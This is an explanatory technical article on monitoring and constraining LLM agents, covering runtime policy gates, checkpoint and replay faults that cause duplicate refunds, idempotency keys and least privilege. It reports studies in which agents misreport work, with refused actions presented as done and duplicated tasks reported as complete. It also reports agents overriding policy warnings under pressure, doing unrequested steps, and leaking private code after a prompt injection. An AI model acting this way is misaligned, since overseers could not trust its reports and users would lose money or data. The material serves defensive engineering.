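5. If not, the framework discards the text back to the tool name and samples again, with a penalty on the choice that failed. After a set number of failures, it leaves the model an error message.

This needs access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers don't fully expose. For their models, Agent-C checks the finished call and prompts the model again if the call breaks a rule.

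Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run complies with the rules so far, it still complies after any call Agent-C returns. Here, a run complies if some continuation of it could satisfy the rules. For example, if every opened file must later be closed, Agent-C lets the agent open a file because the agent can still close it. If the model tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C marks the ending as an error, but it can't guarantee that the model will ever close the file.

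They tested the system on τ-bench, a benchmark in which one model plays a customer and another plays the company's agent. They added 17 retail tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different account.

| Retail agent | Followed policy | Completed task within policy | Did the forbidden thing under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
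| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |

The 100% figures largely follow from the design, since Agent-C enforces the policy that the researchers then measured. The agents also completed more tasks, which is a more useful result, though part of this gain comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for a task completed by breaking a rule. On airline tasks, Qwen3-32B did slightly better with AgentSpec, completing 38.7% compared with 35.8% with Agent-C. Agent-C also took 480 seconds per ordinary task with that model, compared with 333 seconds without a monitor.

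A monitor's guarantees depend on the accuracy of the events it records. Some τ-bench policies require the customer's explicit confirmation before a change, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool that the model calls to record it. The monitor can therefore guarantee that the model reported a confirmation before the change, but not that the customer gave one. To guarantee that too, a shop could have the customer confirm by pressing a button.

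### Warnings, refusals and early stops

Elkoussy and Perez compared milder and harsher responses to a violation. They gave seven models twelve kinds of procedure to carry out with simple arithmetic tools, in 360 runs per model and setting. Each run's compliance score, from 0 to 1, was the weighted share of rules it satisfied. Ordering was the weakest area for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Calling tools in the wrong order may do no harm in arithmetic, but it matters when an agent pays a refund before asking for approval, even if the amount is right.

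In one setting, the monitor refused a violating call with a warning but let the same call through if the model repeated it. Compliance rose for five of the seven models, most for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 0.60 to 0.87. It fell slightly for the other two, which had already been doing well. In a stricter setting, the monitor ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Three models then scored lower than with no enforcement, because an agent can't recover from its mistake once the run ends.

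Ending a run can also leave a job half done. If the shop's agent has cancelled an order but not yet refunded it, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. A monitor enforcing a payment rule should therefore refuse a prohibited action every time the model tries it, but normally let the run continue.

### Monitors learned from past runs

A developer who doesn't want to write rules can learn a monitor from logs. *Automata from Agent Traces* joins all recorded runs into a tree and merges the points that follow the same action. On twelve datasets, this produced state machines with 7 to 43 states. Features based on these states predicted failure with an AUROC of up to 0.94, meaning that in the best case a randomly chosen failed run was ranked as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. A version that watches runs in progress could stop some failing coding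 runs well before they finished.

Such a monitor estimates risk rather than enforcing a written rule. Its state also depends only on the last action. When the agent proposes a refund after verifying Ana and reading her order, the monitor is in the same state as if the agent had skipped the verification. It could flag an unusual run for a person to review, but enforcing the identity rule requires a monitor that records the verification.

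### Four ways to use the same record

A monitor's record of the task could also help even if the monitor refuses nothing, because the framework could show the record to the model or use it to tell the model what to do next. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* tests these effects separately. In its simulation, a user gives an agent a purchasing plan, with steps such as "select the winning vendor", and then asks for the steps out of order over 44 turns. Halfway through, the user cancels one step and changes some prerequisites. Each run includes traps, such as a request for a step whose prerequisites are unfinished and a new request for a step the agent has already done.

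The record reached the agent at one of four levels:

- **Raw transcript:** the agent has only the plan and the conversation.
- **Checklist:** software adds an accurate list to every message, showing which steps are done, blocked or cancelled.
- **Directive:** a state machine outside the prompt tracks the task, and software adds one instruction, such as "step s10 is already done, do not redo it".
- **Enforcement:** the agent gets the same directive, and a gate refuses any action that contradicts the state machine.

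For the last two levels, the agent's own model built the state machine from the plan. A separate call to the model, the matcher, matched each message to a step. A step counted as done only when the agent had produced a valid receipt, even if the agent claimed to have finished it.

Each combination of model, task size and level (a "cell") had 128 episodes, and the four levels used the same episodes. To carry out a step, the agent had to write a line with that step's code and the current work-order number. The scoring software looked for exact matches. An episode succeeded only if the agent did every requested and permitted step exactly once and nothing else. The table gives the success rates for ten-step plans. "Reasoning" means the model works through the problem in writing before each reply.

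| Level | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Directive | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Enforcement | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Without reasoning, an accurate checklist helped much less than an instruction. In 42 of 52 cases where Qwen3-235B had only the transcript and repeated a finished step, its reply never mentioned that the step was done. The model confirmed that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead. Similarly, if a customer writes a second time about a kettle, a refund agent could confirm that the order exists and the claim is valid, then pay again.

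When the model used reasoning, none of the differences between neighbouring levels was statistically significant on ten-step plans. On 15-step plans with more prerequisites, the model with reasoning still scored only 0.63 with the raw transcript, compared with 0.88 with the checklist, 0.95 with directives and 0.93 with enforcement. Enforcement therefore had no measurable advantage over directives when the model used reasoning.

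Even without reasoning, enforcement's lead over directives depends partly on the scoring. Qwen3-235B sometimes quoted a step's code while declining to do the step, and the main scoring counted this as an action. When the researchers stopped counting these quotes as actions, the score for directives rose to 0.90 on the ten-step plans, and the difference from enforcement was no longer significant.

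The score of 0.98 under enforcement is weak evidence about the model, because a trivial program that tries to carry out every request scores 0.99 behind the same gate. Most of the remaining failures are the kind Schneider's theorem leads one to expect. Across ten sets of 128 episodes with Qwen3-235B, the agent failed 68 times to do a required step. In 35 cases the gate's state machine had wrongly marked the step as blocked, in 17 the model declined a step it had been told to do, and in 16 it wrote a wrong code or number. The gate could not make the agent try again correctly.

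A gate can also enforce its rules and still permit work that nobody asked for. In a version with real tools, when asked for a blocked step, Qwen3.6-35B carried out the prerequisites itself and then the step. Each call was valid when the model made it. Enforcement scored 0.88, no better than directives, but rose to 0.96 when the gate also refused any step the user had not requested.

### When the monitor is wrong

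The researchers corrupted the gate's record in 15-step tasks by flipping some "done" marks and deleting some prerequisites. The success rate fell from 0.98 to 0.72 with an average of 0.8 errors per episode, to 0.41 with two errors, and to 0.06 with six or seven. Most of the damage came from the agent obeying a false directive, such as "already done" for a step it still had to do. An untouched log of receipts would have corrected nearly all of the changed decisions (103 of 105 at the middle error rate). The shop should therefore rebuild its monitor's record from the bank's confirmations whenever it can.

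Rewording the requests had a similar effect. When another model paraphrased them, the matcher's accuracy fell only from 100% to about 97.6%, but the score with directives fell from 0.92 to 0.58 and the score with enforcement from 1.00 to 0.78. The matcher has to interpret 19 requests in each episode, and a single mistake is enough to fail the episode. Scores with the raw transcript and the checklist did not change significantly. Most of the matcher's errors came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition" for "place the main equipment order", which it assigned to the wrong step. The agent interpreted that phrase correctly when it worked from the transcript.

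Refusals can also mislead the user. Qwen3.6-35B often wrote as though it had finished a step that the gate then refused, and 70 of 86 refused actions looked like completed work to the user. This stopped when the gate returned the refusal to the model before the model replied. The shop would need the same arrangement, or its agent could tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the payment software had blocked it.

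### An airline and a simulated week

The researchers also tried enforcement on two benchmarks they had not built. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the booking system doesn't check its own cancellation rules. A model turned the airline's policy into 16 rules, and a gate checked every change to a booking against them and the database. With the gate, Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.54, and episodes with a wrongful change fell from 54% to 35%. The agent made 26 rule-breaking changes without the gate and none with it.

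Weaker uses of the same rules raised the success rate almost as much, to 0.52 when the agent saw which actions the policy allowed and 0.49 when it could override a refusal by repeating the call. But four violations got through in one case and eight in the other. In one violation, the simulated customer insisted that a colleague had promised a cancellation, and the agent overrode the warning "as a goodwill gesture".

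In PM-Bench, an agent goes through a simulated week and must recognise when each of 81 scored intentions is due, sometimes from a cue in a short story. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken actions. Showing Qwen3-235B the record raised its score from 0.67 to 0.77, while the directive and enforcement versions reached only 0.70 to 0.72. For Qwen3.6-35B, a gate that blocked any action the matcher did not identify as due lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.55. It refused about 22 actions per run, of which 17 were actually due. When the gate refused only actions recorded as finished or cancelled, the score was 0.66. All these runs used the same simulated week, so the effect sizes may differ in other weeks.

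### Whether stronger models make enforcement unnecessary

There is some evidence that reasoning helps models avoid out-of-order actions without a monitor. It more than doubled Qwen3-235B's success on ten-step plans when the model worked from the raw transcript. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in all 32 episodes from the transcript alone when instructed to do each step only once. It also obeyed every directive not to act. Newer models will probably make even fewer such mistakes, so a monitor may have almost nothing to refuse in a well-described job with a cooperative user.

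But 32 successes in a row are weak evidence that an agent will reliably follow a rule about money. An agent that fails 9% of the time would still produce such a streak about one time in twenty. The same model had succeeded in only 16 of the 32 episodes when the instructions left out the sentence about doing each step once, so its reliability depended on somebody thinking to include it.

A model's size also poorly predicts how often it tries to break a rule. On the airline tasks, the gate's rules would have caught a violation in 24% of episodes with Qwen3-235B but only 3.5% with the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B. The gate made no significant difference to the smaller model, whose errors were mostly wrong flights or payment details within permitted changes. When Kamath and colleagues tested models under attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the forbidden action in 29% of retail tasks and the far smaller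 Qwen3-8B in 18%. With 17 tasks, that gap could be chance, but the result does not support the idea that capability alone protects an agent from a dishonest customer.

Stronger models therefore weaken the case for enforcement as a way to raise average performance. They don't replace a guarantee.

According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, failures must be frequent and identifiable from the recorded state, and the monitor's judgement must be accurate, for enforcement to improve average performance. A second refund on the same order is identifiable because the bank's records show the first. Records can't determine whether a kettle that "rattles and smells of burning" counts as damaged, and a monitor that relied on a model's answer would refuse some honest customers. Frequency matters less when a single failure is expensive. A shop should have a rule that stops one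 40,000-euro payment a year, even if the rule would barely change a benchmark score.

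## Workflow engines: checkpoints, replay and retries

A rule against second refunds works only if the software has a record of the first. Suppose the server running the shop's agent crashes after the bank pays a customer but before the agent saves the confirmation. When the server restarts, its records show an approved refund and no payment. Workflow engines are built to finish interrupted jobs like this one, but their designers assumed that a restarted program would make the same requests again.

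### Durable execution in Temporal

Durable execution means that a job survives the crash of the machine running it and continues where it left off. The workflow engine Temporal achieves this by dividing a program in two. Workflow code decides what happens next. Activities do everything that touches the outside world, which according to Temporal includes database queries and calls to language models. When workflow code asks for an activity, the engine writes the request to an event history, and it adds the result when the activity finishes. Partway through a refund, the history might read:

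1. Started with an email about order 4417.
2. Scheduled "look up order". Result: one kettle, 40 euros.
3. Scheduled "ask model for proposal". Result: refund 40 euros.
4. Scheduled "pay", with order 4417 and 40 euros.

If the server crashes here, another server runs the workflow code again from its first line. When the code reaches the order lookup, the engine returns the recorded result from the history without contacting the database. It does the same for the model's proposal. By the time the code reaches the payment, it has rebuilt the state it had before the crash. The payment has no recorded result, so the engine tries it again.

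Replay works only if the workflow code is deterministic. *Workflow Determinism*, a page on Temporal's community site, defines this as producing the same sequence of commands given the same history. The engine checks each command against the event at the same position in the history. If the code used the server's clock to choose between sending a payment and sending a letter, a later replay could produce the command for a letter where the history has a payment, and the engine would report an error. A developer who swaps two steps in the code while jobs are running can cause the same error.

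The check compares an activity's type and ID but not its arguments. A refund amount still can't change on a retry because, according to Temporal, a scheduled activity keeps its recorded arguments on every attempt.

### Restoring the latest checkpoint

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints instead. LangGraph, for example, saves the state of its graph after each round of execution. After a crash, it loads the latest checkpoint and runs the steps that follow, including their model calls and tool calls. If a node had paid the customer but not finished before the crash, it starts again from the beginning.

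*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared what different checkpoints contain. LangGraph and CrewAI save the framework's own state, such as messages and finished steps. The coding agent Cline saves the project's files, and E2B saves a whole virtual machine, including its memory and running programs. None of them can restore an outside system, such as a bank, to an earlier state.

Replay and checkpoints can therefore both go wrong when a crash falls between an outside action and the saving of its record. Saving the record first doesn't fix this, because if the shop's software records a payment and crashes before making it, it will skip that payment when it recovers. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and made each one fail between the action and the record. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the action came first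 and in 93 when the record came first. They chose the worst possible moment for the failure, so these numbers don't estimate how often real crashes cause damage.

### Timeouts, retries, idempotency keys and sagas

A timeout limits how long a program waits for a reply. It prevents an unresponsive service from blocking the job forever, but it doesn't show whether the service acted. If a payment request times out, for example, the bank may never have received the request, or it may have made the payment and lost the connection before confirming.

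A retry sends the request again. This handles temporary failures, such as a dropped connection, but may repeat the action. By default, Temporal retries an activity until it succeeds, which Temporal's *Life Without Idempotency* calls "at least once" execution. Allowing only one attempt gives "at most once" execution, but then an action such as a customer's refund may never happen. AWS warns in the documentation for its durable execution software that neither of its two retry settings guarantees that a step runs exactly once.

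An idempotency key makes a repeated request harmless. The caller attaches the key to the request, and the service carries out at most one request per key. The payment company Stripe, for example, returns the original charge when it receives the same key with the same details, and rejects the request if the details differ (Li, 2026, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*). The key works only if the service supports it and the caller reuses the same key when it retries.

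A saga handles a job that stops partway. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, wanted to avoid database transactions that locked data for hours. They split a long transaction into short ones, T₁ … Tₙ, and gave each step Tᵢ a compensating transaction Cᵢ that undoes its effect. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences runs:

- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, if everything succeeds;
- T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁, if the job stops after step j.

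In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a customer reserves seats on several flights, and the system cancels the reservations already made if it can't complete the rest. A cancellation subtracts one from the number of reserved seats instead of restoring the old number, because other customers may have booked in the meantime.

If the shop cancels an order and then can't pay the refund, a saga can reinstate the order. But a saga can't undo an email that a customer has read, and it relies on a record of which steps took place. If a confirmation is lost, that record is incomplete, so a saga can't replace an idempotency key.

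### What a model call changes

Replaying a recorded model call is as safe as replaying a recorded database query, because the engine returns the saved text without contacting the model. If a crash comes before the engine has saved the text, the engine calls the model again and may get different text. This does no harm if nothing has acted on the lost text. But if a developer puts the model call and the resulting payment in one activity or graph node, a crash can erase the model's payment request after the payment has gone through.

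Removing random sampling doesn't fully solve this. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that rounding differences in graphics processors can change the tokens between runs, even when the software always picks the most likely token.

Wu and colleagues measured how often restored agents diverge. They tested five checkpoint systems on each of 347 runs from two agent benchmarks, for 1,735 executions. In each execution, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and ran the relevant steps after it three more times, with DeepSeek-v4 as the model. In 67.7% of executions, a replay differed from the original in a way that could affect the task's outcome. Many of these differences may have been acceptable, since a task can have several good solutions.

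Mistral AI makes a similar allowance in its workflow documentation. A retried activity must lead to the same observable outcome, but its output doesn't have to match byte for byte. For example, a retry can word a customer's letter differently if the first draft was never sent. Different wording is dangerous, though, when software uses it to recognise a repeated request.

### How one refund becomes two

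Suppose the shop's framework restores checkpoints, and the model writes the payment's reference, which the bank treats as an idempotency key.

1. The framework saves a checkpoint showing an agreed refund of 40 euros for order 4417.
2. The model requests the payment with the note "broken kettle" and the reference "kettle-4417".
3. The bank pays, but the server crashes before the confirmation arrives.
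4. The framework restores the checkpoint, which contains neither the request nor its reference.
5. The model runs again. It requests 40 euros with the note "item damaged in transit" and the reference "refund-4417-damage".
6. The bank has never received this reference, so it pays another 40 euros.

The customer now has 80 euros, and the agent's records show one refund. Both payments look legitimate to the bank.

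A key computed in software can still change between attempts. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* warns against random keys and timestamps generated at retry time. It recommends a hash, a short code computed from the workflow's ID, the type of task and the body of the request. This works for an ordinary program, but if the body includes a note written by the model, changing "broken kettle" to "item damaged in transit" on a retry changes the hash.

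The shop should instead use ordinary code to create the key once the refund is agreed and save it with the amount and recipient before contacting the bank. If the software saved the key only after the payment, a crash in between could lose it. If the key existed only in the model's conversation, restoring a checkpoint could erase it, and the model might generate a different one. After a restart, the software sends the saved request again without asking the model to rewrite it.

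In Temporal, the workflow can pass the idempotency key to the payment activity as an argument, and arguments stay the same across retries. In *Handling & Testing idempotency in java*, a developer on Temporal's forum builds a key from the run's ID and the activity's ID, neither of which depends on a model.

A key identifies one decision to pay. If the customer writes again next week and the agent opens another refund for the same kettle, that refund gets a new key and the bank will pay it. Preventing the second payment requires a monitor that checks the bank's records for earlier refunds.

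### How often agents repeat an action

Li tested how agents behave when they can't tell whether an action has taken effect. The benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment. An agent gets a task, such as charging three customers and notifying the finance team, and is told to do everything exactly once. LIMBO injects one of twelve kinds of fault, except in some episodes that run without a fault for comparison. A separate ledger records every action that took effect, so a duplicate charge still counts as a duplicate if the agent refunds it. The study covered 25,930 episodes with nine models.

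When an action had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked before retrying. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%. But the strongest models made duplicates in 56% of episodes when the original request was still on its way and took effect after the timeout, and in 74% when the network delivered one request twice. No error appears in that last case, so the agent has no reason to check, and only a key sent with the original request can help prevent the duplicate.

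Li then changed the services so that every action at risk of duplication accepted an idempotency key. Originally, only billing and one social media platform accepted one. The table shows how often four models, three of them from the stronger group, produced duplicates.

| Fault | Keys on two services | Keys wherever needed |
|---|---|---|
| Action succeeds, request times out | 9% | 4% |
| Action succeeds, server reports an error | 21% | 6% |
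| Action takes effect after the timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Batch of actions stops halfway | 25% | 0% |
| Network delivers the request twice | 74% | 7% |

When services accepted keys, agents attached them in 98% of episodes with a fault. Adding software to attach keys automatically increased the share of tasks completed exactly once to 99%. The framework made little difference. Three existing agent programs, including Codex, and a minimal loop produced similar numbers of duplicates when they ran the same models.

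Some safeguards made results worse. Automatic retries by the software beneath the model reduced exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, because the software repeated actions before the model could check them. Another tool checked the service before allowing a retry. With this tool, GPT-6 Sol asked a human operator for help less often, and its duplicate rate after late-arriving requests rose from 50% to 71%. The tool's check couldn't detect a request still in transit either.

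The shop also can't rely on the agent to report a mistake. In the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

### Why checking the bank's records can fail

Li proves that an agent which only checks and retries cannot guarantee exactly-once execution if requests may take effect arbitrarily late. Suppose a payment request times out, the bank doesn't support keys, and either of two things has happened:

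- The request never reached the bank and never will.
- The request is delayed, and the bank will carry it out δ seconds after the timeout.

Suppose also that the agent always completes the refund within T seconds in the first case, which it can do only by sending another request. Let λ be the time a payment takes to appear in the bank's records. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent sees the same timeout and the same empty records in both cases until it retries. So it must also retry in the second case, and the bank eventually carries out both requests.

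The proof assumes that the agent always finishes the job when the first request has disappeared. An agent that sometimes stops and asks a person can avoid the duplicate, but it no longer guarantees completion on its own. If the bank promises that no request takes effect more than Δ seconds after it was sent, the agent can also wait Δ + λ seconds, after which the records are conclusive.

Li also tested this workaround. When late requests always took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking achieved 99% exactly-once success. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, software that waited an hour achieved only 84%, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes. With keys attached automatically, the success rate was 94% and the average episode took 1.5 minutes. Li chose the distribution of delays, so a real bank would give different figures. If a bank published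 a short maximum delay, waiting would be reasonable.

A second proposition shows why keys avoid the problem. If the service carries out each key at most once and returns the original result for repeats, the agent can resend the same request until it gets an acknowledgement. The retries ensure at least one payment and the service allows at most one. (For a batch of actions, the service must also resume an interrupted batch where it stopped.)

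Models in LIMBO rarely changed a key between attempts. When requests arrived late, none of the 432 retries with the original key produced a duplicate. Only two retries used a new key, and both caused duplicates. By contrast, when Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to a checkpoint before a payment, all ten restored runs paid twice, while none of ten runs without a restore did. They used a different and weaker model, Qwen3-32B, but the restore probably explains much of the difference. An agent in LIMBO could copy the key from its first request, which was still in the conversation, but a restored agent no longer had that request.

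### A contract for resuming

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, specifies what a framework should guarantee when a run continues after a pause or a crash. The contract has six properties:

- **Prefix continuation:** the run continues from the last saved state, or from an identical state rebuilt from the saved record.
- **Effect exactly-once:** no outside action happens twice on the same branch of a run.
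- **Fork determinism:** if a user deliberately returns to a pause and gives a new answer, the new branch follows that answer.
- **Checkpoint validity:** the framework refuses to save data that doesn't fit the declared format.
- **Consume-once:** each pause accepts one answer, and an accidental repeat has no effect.
- **Recovery determinism:** identical saved records lead to identical decisions about what to run again.

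A framework that never resumed anything would satisfy all six properties, so Khan adds a liveness requirement that the run eventually finishes. A program checked every reachable state of a model that follows the contract, first with 59 states and then with 7.4 million, and found no violation of the six properties. A further proof covers models of any size. These results show that the properties can hold together, but not whether existing frameworks satisfy them.

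For those, Khan ran tests without a language model. Each test performed fixed steps, stopped or killed the program, resumed it and counted the outside effects in a separate log. The table shows the results for unfinished runs restored after a crash or from a saved pause.

| Framework | Documented behaviour | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Completed steps don't run again | A completed step ran again after a crash |
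| CrewAI 1.15.2, checkpoint feature | Completed work doesn't run again | A completed step ran again after a crash |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, waiting for an event | Work before the wait may run again | It ran again |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Interrupted runs can resume | A run that crashed inside a step could not resume |

A fifth framework, AutoGen, repeated no effects when Khan restored the same saved state twice. CrewAI's own data looked correct afterwards because the framework had rebuilt its state from the initial values. The repeated action appeared only in the separate log. A shop that checked only the framework's records would miss the second payment.

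LangGraph didn't repeat completed work after a run paused normally. But in a test with five separate save operations, killing the program after any of the first four led to repeated work. When 16 processes answered the same pause at once, one approval released the action 16 times.

Khan first tried to fix that last fault by adding a check where the framework saves the answer, but the check rejected the extra process only after that process had acted. Moving the check to where the framework loads the checkpoint solved the problem in all ten trials on each of two databases. A process must therefore succeed in claiming an approval before it starts the action.

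The contract is Khan's own proposal, and the tests cover only particular features in particular versions. Still, three of the frameworks violated guarantees in their own documentation, which is a stronger finding than their failure to meet a new standard. DBOS, a workflow engine that records the result of each step, passed every test Khan ran on it, although it took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph's checkpoints to act on an answer given during a pause.

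### Retrying an old decision or making a new one

A user may repeat a request deliberately, for example by restoring an old checkpoint to try something else. A framework should ignore an accidental repeat and carry out a deliberate new attempt, but Khan proves that it can't tell them apart if both arrive as the same message. The message therefore needs an extra field that marks a new branch.

Zheng and colleagues propose a similar distinction for tool calls. Their design keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a call with the same meaning as a logged one gets the old result, and a different call requires an explicit new branch. A language model would compare the meanings and could make mistakes. The researchers have not yet tested the design. Saving the original request and its key avoids this comparison for ordinary retries.

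They also found that a restored run can try to reuse a single-use approval. In two trials, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again. A service that kept a list of used approvals refused it. The restored agent has no memory of using the approval, so the record of its use must be kept outside the state that a restore rolls back.

Wu and colleagues found further mismatches in their 1,735 executions. In 67.2%, the checkpoint omitted something inside the agent's system that the task depended on. In 28%, the restored parts came from different moments. For example, a program's files might return to an earlier version while the agent's notes still record a successful test of the later one. Only 2.3% involved a forgotten outside action, mainly because few of the benchmark tasks had lasting effects on outside services. A refund agent has such effects in almost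 every successful run, so the shop can take little reassurance from the low figure.

E2B's snapshots of the whole machine showed no missing or mismatched internal state, but replays diverged in about half of its runs, and a snapshot can't update facts that have changed outside. Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 phrases in the agents' state, such as "now" and "current state", whose meaning depended on when they were read. If the shop's agent saves "the return period is still open now", a restored run may rely on that a week after the period has ended. The shop should save the deadline and have the payment software check it again before paying.

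## Least privilege when the agent's needs are not known in advance

A workflow engine can ensure that the shop pays an agreed refund only once, but it doesn't limit which payments the agent can request. Least privilege is meant to set that limit. It is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that every program and user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, quotes their reasons for it. The principle limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact and go wrong.

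Let N be the set of operations a job needs, each paired with a resource, such as "read order 4417", and let G be the set the owner grants. Least privilege requires G = N. Anything in G but not in N is excess, which can be used by mistake or by an attacker, while anything in N but not in G is a shortfall, which blocks legitimate work. An agent's owner usually has to estimate N, and granting less reduces the excess but risks a larger shortfall.

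N also depends on how the agent does the job. The shop could compensate a customer with a card refund or a voucher, which need different permissions. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends comparing workable plans by the authority they require before trimming the permissions for one of them.

### Permission and authority

A component's permissions cover what it may do directly, while its authority also includes what it can cause other components to do. Suppose the refund agent can't make payments but may edit the notes on an order, and an old nightly program pays any order whose notes contain "refund agreed". The agent can cause a payment by writing that phrase in the notes, so it has the authority to pay without having the permission.

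The distinction comes from the computer scientist Mark Miller. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro objected that earlier analyses of access control considered only the arrangement of permissions. In *Permission and Authority Revisited*, Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) later proposed formal versions of Miller's definitions. For agents, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) define effective authority in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* as everything the agent can cause the system to do, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. A reviewer who checks only the agent's own permissions would miss the nightly program.

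### Least agency

In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, released one for agents. The list includes tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privilege (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). OWASP also introduced the term "least agency", which the security company Aikido summarises as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks.

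Least privilege limits which actions an agent can take, and least agency also limits how much it decides by itself. For example, two refund agents might both have permission to pay 40 euros. One chooses the amount, while the other only identifies the order and ordinary code looks up the price. If the shop always refunds the full price, the first agent's extra freedom has no benefit. ThreatLocker, another security company, notes that OWASP's term applies particularly to autonomy that adds no value.

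### The refund agent's policy at four levels

The shop can enforce least privilege through the tools it gives the agent, the arguments it accepts for them, the credentials it issues and the sandbox the agent runs in. Suppose Ana writes about a broken 40-euro kettle, order 4417, and the shop's software has already verified her identity.

The framework gives the agent only the six tools that the shop's state machine uses. The agent has no tool for browsing the web, running commands, or changing prices or bank details. A policy gate checks the arguments of every call.

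| Tool | What the gate allows |
|---|---|
| Search orders | Orders on Ana's account |
| Read order | Orders on Ana's account, with card numbers removed |
| Propose refund | An order on Ana's account, for at most the price paid minus earlier refunds |
| Request approval | The stored proposal, sent to the supervisor on duty |
| Request payment | The stored proposal, paid to the original card, with a recorded approval above 100 euros |
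| Write to customer | Ana's address on file, no attachments, at most three letters |

A credential is a key or token that proves to a service that a program may use it. With a permanent key to the payment service, the shop would depend entirely on the gate. Instead, a separate program can issue three short-lived tokens for this ticket:

- The database token can read Ana's orders for 30 minutes.
- The mail token can send letters to Ana until the ticket closes.
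- The payment token, issued only after the gate has accepted the proposal, can refund up to 40 euros on order 4417 for ten minutes. It must still accept retries with the same idempotency key.

The framework holds the tokens outside the model's prompt. If the bank doesn't offer tokens this narrow, the shop can put its own small payment service in front of the bank.

The sandbox lets the agent's process read its program files and the folder for this ticket, and write to a temporary folder that the system deletes afterwards. The process can connect only to the model provider, the order database, the payment service and the mail server. It can't start other programs, and the operating system limits its memory and running time. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), systems typically implement least privilege by isolating a component in a sandbox that they can monitor from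 outside.

The levels catch different problems. A sandbox can't distinguish a refund of 40 euros from one of 4,000, because both requests go to the same payment server. The gate can, but it won't detect a compromised software library opening its own network connection, because this doesn't involve a tool call. The payment token limits the loss if the gate has a bug.

### Temporary access in practice

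Parkinson and colleagues show how much a broad token can expose. A coding assistant connected to the code-hosting site GitHub with an older type of token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. In a reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private code. A token limited to reading one repository would have prevented this, but the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access. GitHub also offers tokens that cover only named repositories and permissions and expire after an hour.

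In July 2026, Microsoft published guidance on managing this kind of changing access. Microsoft recommends that each agent have its own identity, a written purpose and a named human owner. The agent's roles should match small units of work, such as "create a draft ticket", with separate roles for reading and writing. Developers should also limit the agent to an approved set of tools.

When a task needs more than the minimal role, the agent should get just-in-time access, such as a temporary role, a short-lived token or approval for one action. The extra access ends when the workflow ends, but the agent keeps the same identity throughout, so logs can show which agent acted and under what role. Every service that receives a call should check the permissions again instead of relying on the orchestration framework.

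Microsoft also describes how an agent's access grows unintentionally. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants more write access than the fixes require. Just-in-time access prevents the extra permissions from becoming permanent, but somebody still has to work out what each task needs.

### Why an agent's needs are hard to list

An engineer can in principle work out which permissions a conventional program needs by reading its code before it runs. Even so, owners often grant too many. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub.

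The permissions an agent needs depend on the user's request. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user asking a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The agent needs to open the issue's page and write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the system must choose new permissions while untrusted text from the page is already in the agent's context. Clearing the context would be safer, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

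What an agent needs access to can also depend on what it finds. In an example from *Trident* (2026), a user asks an agent to handle the requests in a caterer's email and pay from the team's account. The email, which an outsider wrote, determines who gets paid, how much, and what else needs doing. A policy fixed beforehand will be either too broad or too narrow. If the user just says "do what the email says", no policy can always separate the user's wishes from an attacker's.

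A general tool such as a shell, which runs text commands on a computer, is one entry in the list of tools but can do thousands of things, including reading passwords, deleting files and contacting other machines. Checking the command's text is a weak defence, because if a gate forbids the usual command for deleting files, the agent can write a short program that deletes them. Agentic AI Secured reports that OWASP advises avoiding open-ended tools such as a shell. This works for the refund agent, but a coding agent usually needs a shell, so its sandbox has to provide most of the protection.

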